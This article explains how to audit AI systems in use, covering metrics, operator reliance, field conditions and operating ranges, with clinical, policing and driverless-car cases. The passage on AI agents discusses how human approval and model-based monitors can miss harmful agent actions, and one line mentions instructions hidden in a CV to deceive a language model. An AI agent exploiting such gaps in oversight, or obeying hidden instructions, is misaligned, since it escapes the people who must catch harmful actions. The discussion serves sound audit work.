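# Recurring tests and audits of AI systems in use: operators, field conditions, test data and performance metrics

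## What it means to audit an AI system already in use

An audit of an AI system in use examines how well the system works after an organisation has started to rely on it. Developers normally test a system before release, on cases and in conditions they choose. Hospitals, police forces and employers then use it on other cases, with other equipment and staff, and it may perform differently. Auditors try to measure that difference, and they have to repeat the measurement because staff, equipment and cases keep changing.

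Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease uses a model that had matched specialists at reading photographs of the retina in tests. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, found that when nurses in eleven Thai clinics used the software, it required better photographs than clinics short of resources could always take. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

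*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease in a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's health system. Google has since counted more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. The problems in the clinics came from field conditions rather than the model's accuracy. Nurses photographed dozens of patients at speed in poor light, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and patients with a rejected photograph had to come back. Earlier tests gave little indication of these problems. One of them used 25,326 Thai images, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough for a reader to judge.

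### The system and the people around it

A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for disease. An AI system is the model plus the software, settings, data feeds and procedures through which people use it. In the Thai clinics, the system included the minimum image quality, the upload over the clinic's internet connection and the rule about return visits. An auditor who examined only the model would have found little to report.

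The distinction matters even more for general-purpose language models, because one model can be used in many systems. A company may use the same model in a customer-service chat and in a tool that ranks job applicants. An audit of the chat is little help in assessing the ranking tool, because the prompts, users and consequences of a mistake are all different.

The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, here Google. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the clinic. The operator is the person who acts on the output or overrides it, here the nurse. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a hospital builds a triage tool for its own wards.

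The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "operator" in another sense. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the term covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Google and the clinic would both be operators in that sense, but the nurse, as an employee, would not.

### Tests, monitoring and audits

In a test, the tester runs a system on cases with known answers, under conditions the tester sets, and obtains a score. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use, whether or not anyone judges if the results are good enough. In an audit, the auditor examines a system against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor can check, and reports a finding. Auditors usually use both tests and monitoring records, so the three activities overlap in practice, and some common cases are hard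 to classify.

A vendor's benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test cases that developers use to compare their models. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what exactly the vendor claims, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions whose results people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. An auditor could accept such a score as evidence after rerunning the test. Even then, the score would usually describe only the model, so the auditor would still have to examine the system around it.

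A live dashboard is a form of monitoring. A hospital might chart the number of alerts each day, the share of missing inputs and the delay before data arrive. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found that missing inputs and late data gave early warning of trouble in clinical AI systems, while measures that depended on patients' outcomes lagged because outcomes take time to reach the records. But a dashboard has no end point, and nobody has to draw a conclusion from it. Its data become audit evidence when someone takes a period of the record, checks the numbers, compares them with a criterion and reports the result.

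One-off academic studies differ in how closely they resemble audits. Beede and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses to learn what affected the software's performance, which is field research with no pass mark. Kopanitsa's study comes much closer to an audit because it has a criterion, records the author could examine, and a published finding. It covered four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, none of which had been retrained or had its settings changed, and compared their performance after deployment with their performance at validation, the testing that preceded it. Performance at validation did not remain stable in any of the four. The study identifies them only as Systems A to D, which limits what a patient or regulator could do with the finding.

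A certificate on a process is probably the most misleading of the hard cases. An inspector may confirm that a provider keeps proper records, trains its staff and reviews its risks. This is a real audit, with criteria, evidence and a finding, but it is an audit of the provider's organisation. The certificate could be accurate even if the provider's software turned away a fifth of the patients at a clinic.

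Article 3 of the AI Act, as it stood in May 2026, contained 68 definitions but did not define an audit. It defined "testing data" as data for confirming a system's expected performance *before* it goes on the market, and "post-market monitoring" as the provider's own collection and review of experience from use. Neither term covers an outside examination of a system that a deployer is using.

Specialists have not agreed on the boundary between monitoring and auditing either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected practitioners' views. Participants in the workshops behind it asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The report lists this among the open questions, along with how often to monitor. Its working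 definition may explain some of the confusion. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, which includes most of what an auditor does except reaching a verdict.

The report rests on three online workshops in April and May 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 participants from US federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third, for members of NIST's AI Consortium, had 157. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks, along with excerpts from the papers, by theme. A first draft of the themes came from NIST staff with some help from three language models, and participants in the largest workshop criticised it before the reviewers settled on six categories of monitoring:

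- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure;
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether its outputs are transparent and of high quality;
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts: what wide downstream effects it has, for example on human flourishing.

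Nobody recorded the workshops, and the quotations come from notes. The report records what practitioners worry about but cannot show how common each problem is. Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks in the workshops than of the excerpts from the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the human side. An audit of how well a system performs its task draws mainly on the first three categories. Security requires different methods because attackers look for the worst case, whereas an audit of ordinary use examines typical performance.

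### Why accuracy measured elsewhere does not carry over

A good test result in one place can't be assumed to hold everywhere. *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2021 law review article by Ho, Black and colleagues, makes this case most clearly, arguing that two kinds of change occur between a system's test and its use.

The first is domain shift, a difference between the data that developers built or tested a system on and the data it meets in use. A machine-learning model learns patterns from a set of examples, and guarantees about its accuracy depend on new cases resembling those examples. Ho and colleagues write that we have little sense of how well the model will do on cases that do not. Vendors of face recognition were reporting accuracies above 99% on NIST's tests and on sets such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs whose creators warn that no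 result on it shows that a system is fit for any commercial purpose. The collection contains relatively few women, very few people of many ethnicities, and few images with poor lighting or low resolution. NIST's images, which were mug shots or pre-cropped press and amateur photographs, were also more controlled than those in many real uses, such as footage from police body cameras.

The other kind of change, institutional shift, is a difference in how organisations and their staff interpret and use the same output. Ho and colleagues imagine two neighbouring police departments that run the same software on the same pictures and get sharply different results in practice. As a real example of how this could happen, they note that Amazon advised police users of its Rekognition software to accept a match only at a confidence of 99% or more, while one sheriff's office told a reporter that it neither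 set nor used any confidence threshold. Staff also differ in how far they trust a machine. Some ignore its output, some defer to it when it is plainly useless, and some accept it when it agrees with what they already believed.

The part of this argument about domain shift rested partly on inference. Vendors did not disclose their training images, so Ho and colleagues could say only that there was reason to believe these differed from the images their customers used. The argument also does not show whether there will be a loss or how large it would be. Establishing that requires measurements, and those from medicine are mixed.

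*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that the software flagged, was 7–8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark data. This loss was moderate, and the average time to a treatment decision fell from 92 minutes to 68. But sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100% across individual studies, so a hospital can infer little from the average about how the software performs with its own scanner and patients. Similarly, the software in the Thai case remained accurate in the country's health system, but clinics still had trouble with it.

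I think a deployer who relies on a figure from elsewhere should provide some evidence that it holds locally. The direct way to get that evidence is to measure the system's performance where it is used.

Because of the two shifts, an audit must examine the operators, the field conditions, the test data and the metrics. The operators and the field conditions (the physical, technical and organisational circumstances of use) differ between the test and the place of use. An auditor measures this difference with the test data and the metrics, and a poor choice of either can hide it. In the Thai clinics, the hurried nurses and dim rooms differed from the test conditions. A test set of gradable images could not represent the photographs taken there, and accuracy does not count photographs that the software declines to read. Ho and colleagues propose using labelled images from the place of use to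 address domain shift, and randomised tests of users' decisions to address institutional shift.

### Counting errors

Most performance metrics start from counts of four outcomes, which the auditor gets by comparing the system's output in each case with the correct answer, called the ground truth. If what the system is meant to detect is present, the case is a true positive when the system flags it and a false negative when the system misses it. If it is absent, the case is a false positive when the system flags it anyway and a true negative when the system does not.

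Many systems produce a score first and raise an alert only when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also sets off more false alarms. Two rates describe the result: sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that the system flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of all other cases that it flags by mistake.

Neither rate answers the operator's question, which is how likely a given alert is to be right. That is precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

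precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Alhasan and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 5% for the commercial products in their review. Suppose software with exactly those rates reads 10,000 scans in an emergency department where one scan in ten shows a bleed, and another 10,000 in an outpatient clinic where one in a hundred does.

| | Emergency department (base rate 10%) | Outpatient clinic (base rate 1%) |
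|---|---|---|
| True positives | 900 | 90 |
| False negatives | 100 | 10 |
| False positives | 450 | 495 |
| True negatives | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 585 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The software performs equally well in both places on the first two measures, but two in three alerts are correct in the emergency department, compared with about one in seven in the clinic. Radiologists in the clinic might well start to ignore the alerts, in which case the difference in the data would also have changed their behaviour.

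The base rate is one of three things that can change between testing an AI system and using it. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues call these changes covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. Each can be written as a change in a different part of the joint distribution of the input *x* and the correct answer *y*.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, taking retinal photographs in a dim room makes the images darker but doesn't change the patient's disease. An auditor can often detect the shift without ground truth by comparing new inputs with old ones, but needs ground truth to measure how much it has reduced accuracy.

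Prior probability shift occurs when the base rate, *p*(*y*), changes but cases with and without the condition each look the same as before. The table shows an example. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision changes.

Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y*|*x*), so that the same input now needs a different answer. If a health service decides to refer patients at an earlier stage of eye disease, a photograph that correctly led to no referral last month is a missed case this month. The photographs look the same, so a check on the inputs will find nothing. Hospital records can change meaning less visibly. A missing blood test may mean that the doctor thought the patient was well, but once the hospital starts ordering the test for everyone, it probably means that the sample was lost.

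These changes often happen together, and the figure a deployer has may be consistent with several of them. Suppose the emergency department's alerts fall from 1,350 per 10,000 scans to 585. The base rate of bleeds could have fallen from 10% to 1%. The count would also be 585 if the base rate and the 450 false alarms were unchanged but sensitivity had dropped from 90% to 13.5%. The software would then be missing 865 of every 1,000 bleeds. To tell which has happened, somebody has to establish the correct answer for a sample of the scans, including scans that the software did not flag.

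## The people who operate the system

Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, but what happens to a patient or a suspect depends on how an operator responds to those alerts. Suppose the system sends 100 alerts and 50 are correct. Operator A accepts 95% of the correct alerts and 80% of the wrong ones, while operator B accepts 90% of the correct alerts and 20% of the wrong ones.

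| Per 100 alerts, on average | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted | 47.5 | 45 |
| Correct alerts rejected | 2.5 | 5 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 10 | 40 |
| Precision after review | 54% | 82% |

The software is the same in both columns. If *p* is the precision of its alerts, *a* the share of correct alerts that the operator accepts and *c* the share of wrong ones, then:

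precision after review = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

The result depends on the ratio *a*/*c*, which is about 1.2 for A and 4.5 for B. An operator who accepts correct and wrong alerts at the same rate has a ratio of 1 and leaves precision at 50%, no matter how many alerts they reject.

B lets through 30 fewer false alarms than A but discards 2.5 more correct alerts, or one for every twelve false alarms avoided. A hospital looking for bleeds in the brain might still prefer A, but a police force deciding whom to arrest would find that choice hard to defend.

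### Kinds of reliance and how to measure them

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Researchers also use the terms automation bias and algorithm aversion, respectively, for these tendencies. An auditor who has the ground truth, meaning a record of which outputs were correct, can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs an operator accepts (80% for A, 20% for B) and under-reliance as the share of correct outputs the operator rejects (5% for A, 10% for B).

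These rates can mislead, because a radiologist who accepts a false alarm might have mistakenly seen a bleed in that scan without the software. To separate reliance from ordinary error, the auditor also needs to know what operators decide on the same or similar cases without the system's output. Over-reliance is clearest when an operator judges a case correctly without the output and incorrectly with it.

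Selective reliance means that an operator's acceptance of an output depends on something other than how likely it is to be correct, such as a prior opinion of the person concerned. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that, among defendants with moderate risk scores, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants. An auditor measures selective reliance by comparing acceptance rates between groups, using cases with the same score and the same correct answer. An overall rate can hide the problem. An operator who accepts 35% of wrong alerts about one group and 5% about another, with equal numbers of wrong alerts about each, accepts 20% overall, the same as B.

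### The argument for a joint test

The argument for testing operators and system together, and for doing it repeatedly, has four premises:

1. A person usually decides what to do with the output.
2. Different people do different things with the same software.
3. The software's score when tested alone does not predict what people will achieve with it.
4. Operators change as they get used to the system.

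In most of the systems that researchers have studied, a person makes the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the combinations a person decided after seeing the AI's output. That figure reflects how researchers design experiments and may not match practice. The software in the Thai clinics rejected some photographs itself, and AI agents now take many actions that no person reviews. An auditor therefore has to establish who decides what before choosing a test.

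Evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests that some people benefit more than others from the same software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. For part of that time the doctors used GI Genius, software that marks possible polyps on the screen. Seven doctors with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before they had the software and in 39.5% while they used it. Six more experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before and 26.7% with the software, which is not a significant change.

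A Danish trial of the same product found the reverse. According to *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, experts detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 59.9% of patients with the software and 47.3% without it, while less experienced doctors made no significant gain. The two trials also differed in their patients and outcome measures, so the doctors' experience does not explain all of the contrast. Still, a hospital that relied on only one of these trials might have given the software to the wrong staff.

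### What a model's score predicts

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run from Oxford, offers the clearest evidence that a good model can be of little use to the people who consult it. In the trial, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios and said which conditions might be involved and what the patient should do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a health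 website.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

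The transcripts show where the models' knowledge went missing. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases, partly because people left things out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with incomplete information, which the participant supplemented later in only seven. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct, and of the conditions in participants' final answers 38.7% were correct. That improvement multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2, roughly what operator A achieves. (The comparison is loose, since participants could also add conditions of their own.)

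Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper tests without human participants. One used 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20%. In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to real participants' scores. An auditor who wants to save money by simulating operators should first check the simulation against some real operators.

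Because the trial assigned participants at random, it supports the causal claim that these models did not help these people with these scenarios more than their usual sources did. It cannot show how someone with a real and frightening headache would behave, because participants received £2.25 and had nothing at stake. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms, although a higher exam score would not be good evidence of that. Nurses with training and a year's practice might also do better than members of the public trying a tool once or twice.

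Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

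In one experiment in the review, an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, but the pooled data do not test this hypothesis.

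The review averages over very large differences between experiments, and its participants ranged from doctors to students and people doing paid online tasks, so it can't be used to predict how one hospital's staff will do. It does show which comparisons an audit should include. If an auditor compares assisted operators only with unassisted ones, the system will usually look good, even where the operators are making its output worse. An auditor who also scores the system alone can see that loss. Where the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with unassisted people is more useful, because the system can't be used alone.

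### How operators change with use

Most of the experiments in that review gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 of its papers. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback. In those, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.12). In the rest they tended to do slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

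None of the studies varied feedback at random, so the tasks that came with feedback may have been easier to learn for other reasons. The finding is still plausible, because an explanation is hard to judge if you never learn whether it led you to the right answer. Many operators never do. A nurse who refers a patient to a distant hospital may not hear the diagnosis, so an auditor should ask whether anyone tells the nurse.

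Operators may also lose some of their skill after using a system for a long time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

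This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped settle that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

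The Norwegian trial included a third phase, after the software was removed. The experienced doctors then found polyps in 27.2% of patients, compared with 28.3% at the start, and the inexperienced ones in 36.3%, compared with 31.9%. Neither change was significant after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while theirs had stopped, so a loss of skill might be real but temporary. The trial does not rule out a lasting loss, however, since the low end of the confidence interval for the experienced doctors would mean a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The phases also ran in a fixed order over several years, so the software's effect is mixed with that of anything else the doctors learned or forgot.

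Even if the Polish result turns out to have another cause, it shows how an audit can overstate a system's benefit. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with the software. The software seems to help when that rate is compared with the 22.4% on days without it, but not when compared with the 28.4% from before the software arrived. An auditor who measures a system's benefit by switching it off for a while will make this error if operators have lost skill since the system was introduced. Recording operators' performance before the system goes in guards against this, but many deployers will not have done so.

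### Settings, training and workload

An auditor can learn a good deal about operators without running an experiment, for example by checking the system's settings. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used no confidence threshold. According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the software returned the five most similar faces however low their scores. Business Insider, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that deputies did not see the scores. They therefore could not tell a near-certain match from the best of five poor ones. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined* (January 2019) reported that Amazon had supplied documentation but that investigators had received no direct training.

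In its defense, the office told Gizmodo that it treated results as leads rather than matches, and that its policy forbade enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its own slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which Amazon's recommended threshold of 99% might have hidden. An auditor who only checked whether the office followed Amazon's advice would have missed this benefit of having no threshold. To weigh it against the drawbacks, the auditor would also have to count the wrong leads and find out how much work investigators put into each before dropping it.

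Training records and rotas show whether staff had the training and time to review output properly. Logs show how many alerts each operator handles in an hour, how long each one takes and what share the operator accepts. Someone who accepts nearly every alert within two seconds is probably not reviewing them, but a quick reader using a very good system could produce the same log, so logs are better for choosing where to test than for drawing conclusions. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops thought organisations make too little use of such data. The participants also expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. Some employees use AI services on personal accounts, and the deployer's logs do not record this use.

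### Tests in live work

Ho and colleagues propose three randomised tests of operators. They describe the tests for police line-ups, in which an officer compares a suspect's image with candidates that face recognition software may have selected.

- *Disclosure.* The police tell some officers, chosen at random, that software selected the candidate, and do not tell the others. If the officers who know are readier to declare a match, Ho and colleagues count that as evidence of over-reliance. If they are less ready, it suggests aversion.
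- *Shuffled scores.* The software's confidence scores appear next to the wrong results. Officers who use the scores will change their decisions and officers who ignore them will not. A difference by the race or sex of the people in the images would point to selective reliance.
- *Holdout.* A random share of decisions goes through the old procedure, without the software, and the auditor compares the results.

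In the disclosure test, officers should be readier to accept candidates they know came from the software if those candidates really are more likely to be right. The auditor needs ground truth to check whether the additional matches are correct; without it, the test shows only that officers respond to the information. The holdout measures the benefit most directly, subject to the pitfall in the Polish figures.

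All three tests measure decisions, not crime. A larger experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, gave crime predictions to randomly chosen police districts and found no statistically significant fall in crime. Such trials measure what the public cares about, but they are expensive. In face recognition, it is also hard to find a trustworthy outcome to measure, since convictions might rise because the software works or because everyone in the process trusts it too much. The smaller tests can't show the effect of budgets and supervision, which are the same for everyone in one office. Only tests across many offices can do that.

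Airport security tests screeners with threat image projection software, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it presses a button and learns at once that it was a test, and the software logs a hit or a miss. A hospital could similarly slip old scans with established answers into the day's queue, including some on which the AI raised a false alarm.

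An auditor can detect serious over-reliance with only a few inserted cases. Given 20 false alarms, operator A would accept about 16 and operator B about four. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 58–92% for A and 8–42% for B, would not overlap. To detect a smaller difference with reasonable confidence, such as A accepting 95% of correct alerts and B accepting 90%, the auditor would need more than 400 correct alerts for each operator.

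Operators may learn to recognise inserted cases, and frequent tests may make them more alert than usual. The immediate feedback that screeners get also trains them, which is welcome but changes the performance the auditor is trying to measure. An auditor could avoid this by delaying the feedback until the end of the test.

### Blame and harm

Staff may object that testing operators blames them for bad software, and the history of Amazon's Rekognition gives them reason to. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through the software, it matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold too low. But POGO documents that Amazon had itself published an example of police use with a threshold of 85%. After the ACLU's test, Amazon recommended 95% and then, on the same day, 99%. It had also helped the Washington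 County office design its way of working. If a deputy there had followed up a poor match, the causes would have included choices by both the provider and the deployer.

A joint test measures how well people and software perform together, but not which of them is at fault for the result. To find the cause, the auditor can change one condition at a time for the same staff, for instance by showing them the scores or halving the number of alerts. If A starts to perform like B when given twice as long per alert, the problem is workload. Reporting results by site or shift, without names, also helps. The objection still has some force where managers do get names, because they can discipline a nurse much more easily than they can replace a supplier.

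The other objection is that altering live output can harm people, and Ho and colleagues accept that field experiments carry ethical problems and risks to the community. The seriousness of these problems depends on the alteration. Withholding output is defensible when working with and without it are both acceptable practice and nobody knows which is better. The Polish centres could switch their software on and off by date because colonoscopy with and without it was already routine care. Once there is good evidence that a system helps, or that staff can no longer manage as well without it, patients in the holdout are worse off. Shuffling confidence scores is worse, since it gives officers false information about actual suspects, and it should be done only in a replay of closed cases. The system must reveal that an inserted alert is a test before anyone sends an ambulance or makes an arrest.

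Replays and written scenarios avoid nearly all of this but are less realistic. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions once a system succeeds there, which seems right for most audits. A deployer that never tests in live work also puts people at risk, because it will not find out whether the system makes its staff's decisions worse.

### When an AI agent acts with little review

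An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program, often without asking anyone to approve each one. This makes the operator harder to identify. One person may set the task, another may approve occasional requests, and a third may read a summary the next day. For an audit, it is probably most useful to define the operator as whoever can stop or reverse an action before it does damage, which may exclude the person who reads the summary. If nobody can do this, the premise that a person decides is false for that system. The auditor should report this and test the agent by itself, with the permissions it has in use.

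When an agent does ask for approval, the acceptance rates from the start of this section still apply. The auditor can plant harmful requests among harmless ones in an isolated copy of the system and count how many of the harmful ones the operator approves. Someone who sees hundreds of requests a day may well come to approve them all, as operator A nearly does. The auditor must also count harmful actions the agent took without asking, because approval rates don't include them.

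Rao and colleagues quote a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of what they are supposed to monitor. Some deployers use a second language model to check the first. That model does the operator's job, and an auditor can measure its *a* and *c* in the same way, though it may miss the same kinds of errors that the first model makes. Other deployers have a person review a sample. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and a careful reviewer examines 50 chosen at random. On average, the reviewer will find one of the 20. Over a few weeks, these samples give a fair estimate of how often the agent acts harmfully, but an average of 19 harmful actions still go ahead each day.

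## The conditions the system meets in the field

Field conditions, the circumstances in which people use a system, limit what even a careful operator can achieve. A nurse who knows how to photograph a retina still needs a room dark enough to do it in. An auditor can break these conditions into seven parts and check each one:

- *Sensors and input quality:* the make, age and settings of the cameras, scanners or microphones, and the share of inputs that are blurred, dark or incomplete.
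- *Physical setting:* light, noise, temperature, weather and the position of the equipment.
- *Connected software:* the programs that supply the system's data and pass on its output. If a laboratory switches its blood glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, the number for the same patient falls by a factor of 18.
- *Connectivity:* the speed and reliability of the network, and what staff do when it fails.
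- *Workload:* the number of cases per hour, for staff and for computers, at the busiest times as well as on average.
- *Behaviour of the people affected:* whether patients, travellers, job applicants or other drivers know about the system, how familiar they are with it, and how they respond to it.
- *Attempts to deceive the system:* for example, a photograph held up to a face recognition camera, or instructions to a language model hidden in a CV.

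These parts affect one another, which helps explain why the Thai clinics struggled with an accurate model. Beede and colleagues found that only two of the eleven clinics had a separate screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. A nurse with a queue of patients and a slow connection has little time to retake a picture. When one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, it screened 100 patients instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because a rejected photograph could mean an unnecessary trip to a hospital.

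Google's researchers responded by having an eye specialist review each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before anyone referred the patient. This removed some of the burden on patients, even though the model had not improved. The later Thai study and the hundreds of thousands of screenings since then show that the early trouble is over.

### The operating range

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it should be able to handle. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the industry uses, includes limits on place, weather and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular road features. A driverless taxi company might confine its cars to certain streets in one city and take them off the road when it snows. Other AI systems can have a stated operating range too. For software that reads eye photographs,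 it would cover the camera models, the lighting and the kinds of patient.

To compare the range with actual use, an auditor first turns each limit into something measurable, such as the brightness of an image. The auditor then takes a sample of real cases, counts those outside the range and checks whether the system refused them, passed them to a person or answered them as usual. The last is the most dangerous, because the operator gets no warning. If the provider has not stated a range, the auditor can draft one from the conditions of the provider's own tests.

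An audit should count the cases that break at least one limit, because checking each limit separately doesn't show how many cases meet all of them. Suppose a range has seven limits and 95% of cases meet each one. If the limits fail independently, only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of cases meet all seven. The share could be as low as 65% if no case breaks more than one limit, or as high as 95% if the same cases break all seven.

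A system that refuses cases outside its range may still be unsafe to rely on. The Thai software refused poor photographs, which protected its accuracy but left patients without a result. An auditor should therefore ask who deals with the refused cases and whether they have the time.

Systems can also fail in conditions well within their range. Waymo runs driverless taxis on American city streets, where school buses are common. Drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that had stopped to let children off, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation the next month. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained to Waymo that it had counted 19 illegal passes by the company's cars since the start of the school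 year.

Waymo filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The cars stayed on the road, and Waymo had already installed the new software by mid-November. But the Austin district reported more illegal passes after that, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own investigation. The recall therefore didn't establish that the software change had solved the problem.

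In its defence, Waymo said that its cars have far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That can be true even if the cars handle stopped school buses badly, because they encounter them on very little of the distance they drive. An auditor would need to count encounters with stopped buses, and a short trial might not include enough of them. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in every 100. A trial with 50 encounters would have about a 60% chance of recording no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need about 300 encounters.

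The Austin evidence came from cameras on the district's buses. A car's software may not log a violation if it has misread the bus's signals, so an auditor who used only the car's records could miss those violations. Where possible, an audit of field conditions should include a record that does not depend on the system.

### Three kinds of biometric test

Biometric systems recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits. Testers distinguish three kinds of test by how many field conditions each one includes. The international standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2012) covers operational tests and contrasts them with the other two kinds.

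| Kind of test | What happens | What the tester controls | What the test gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Algorithms compare stored images or other samples | The samples, which are the same for every product and come from known people | Live cameras, staff and the behaviour of the people in front of the camera |
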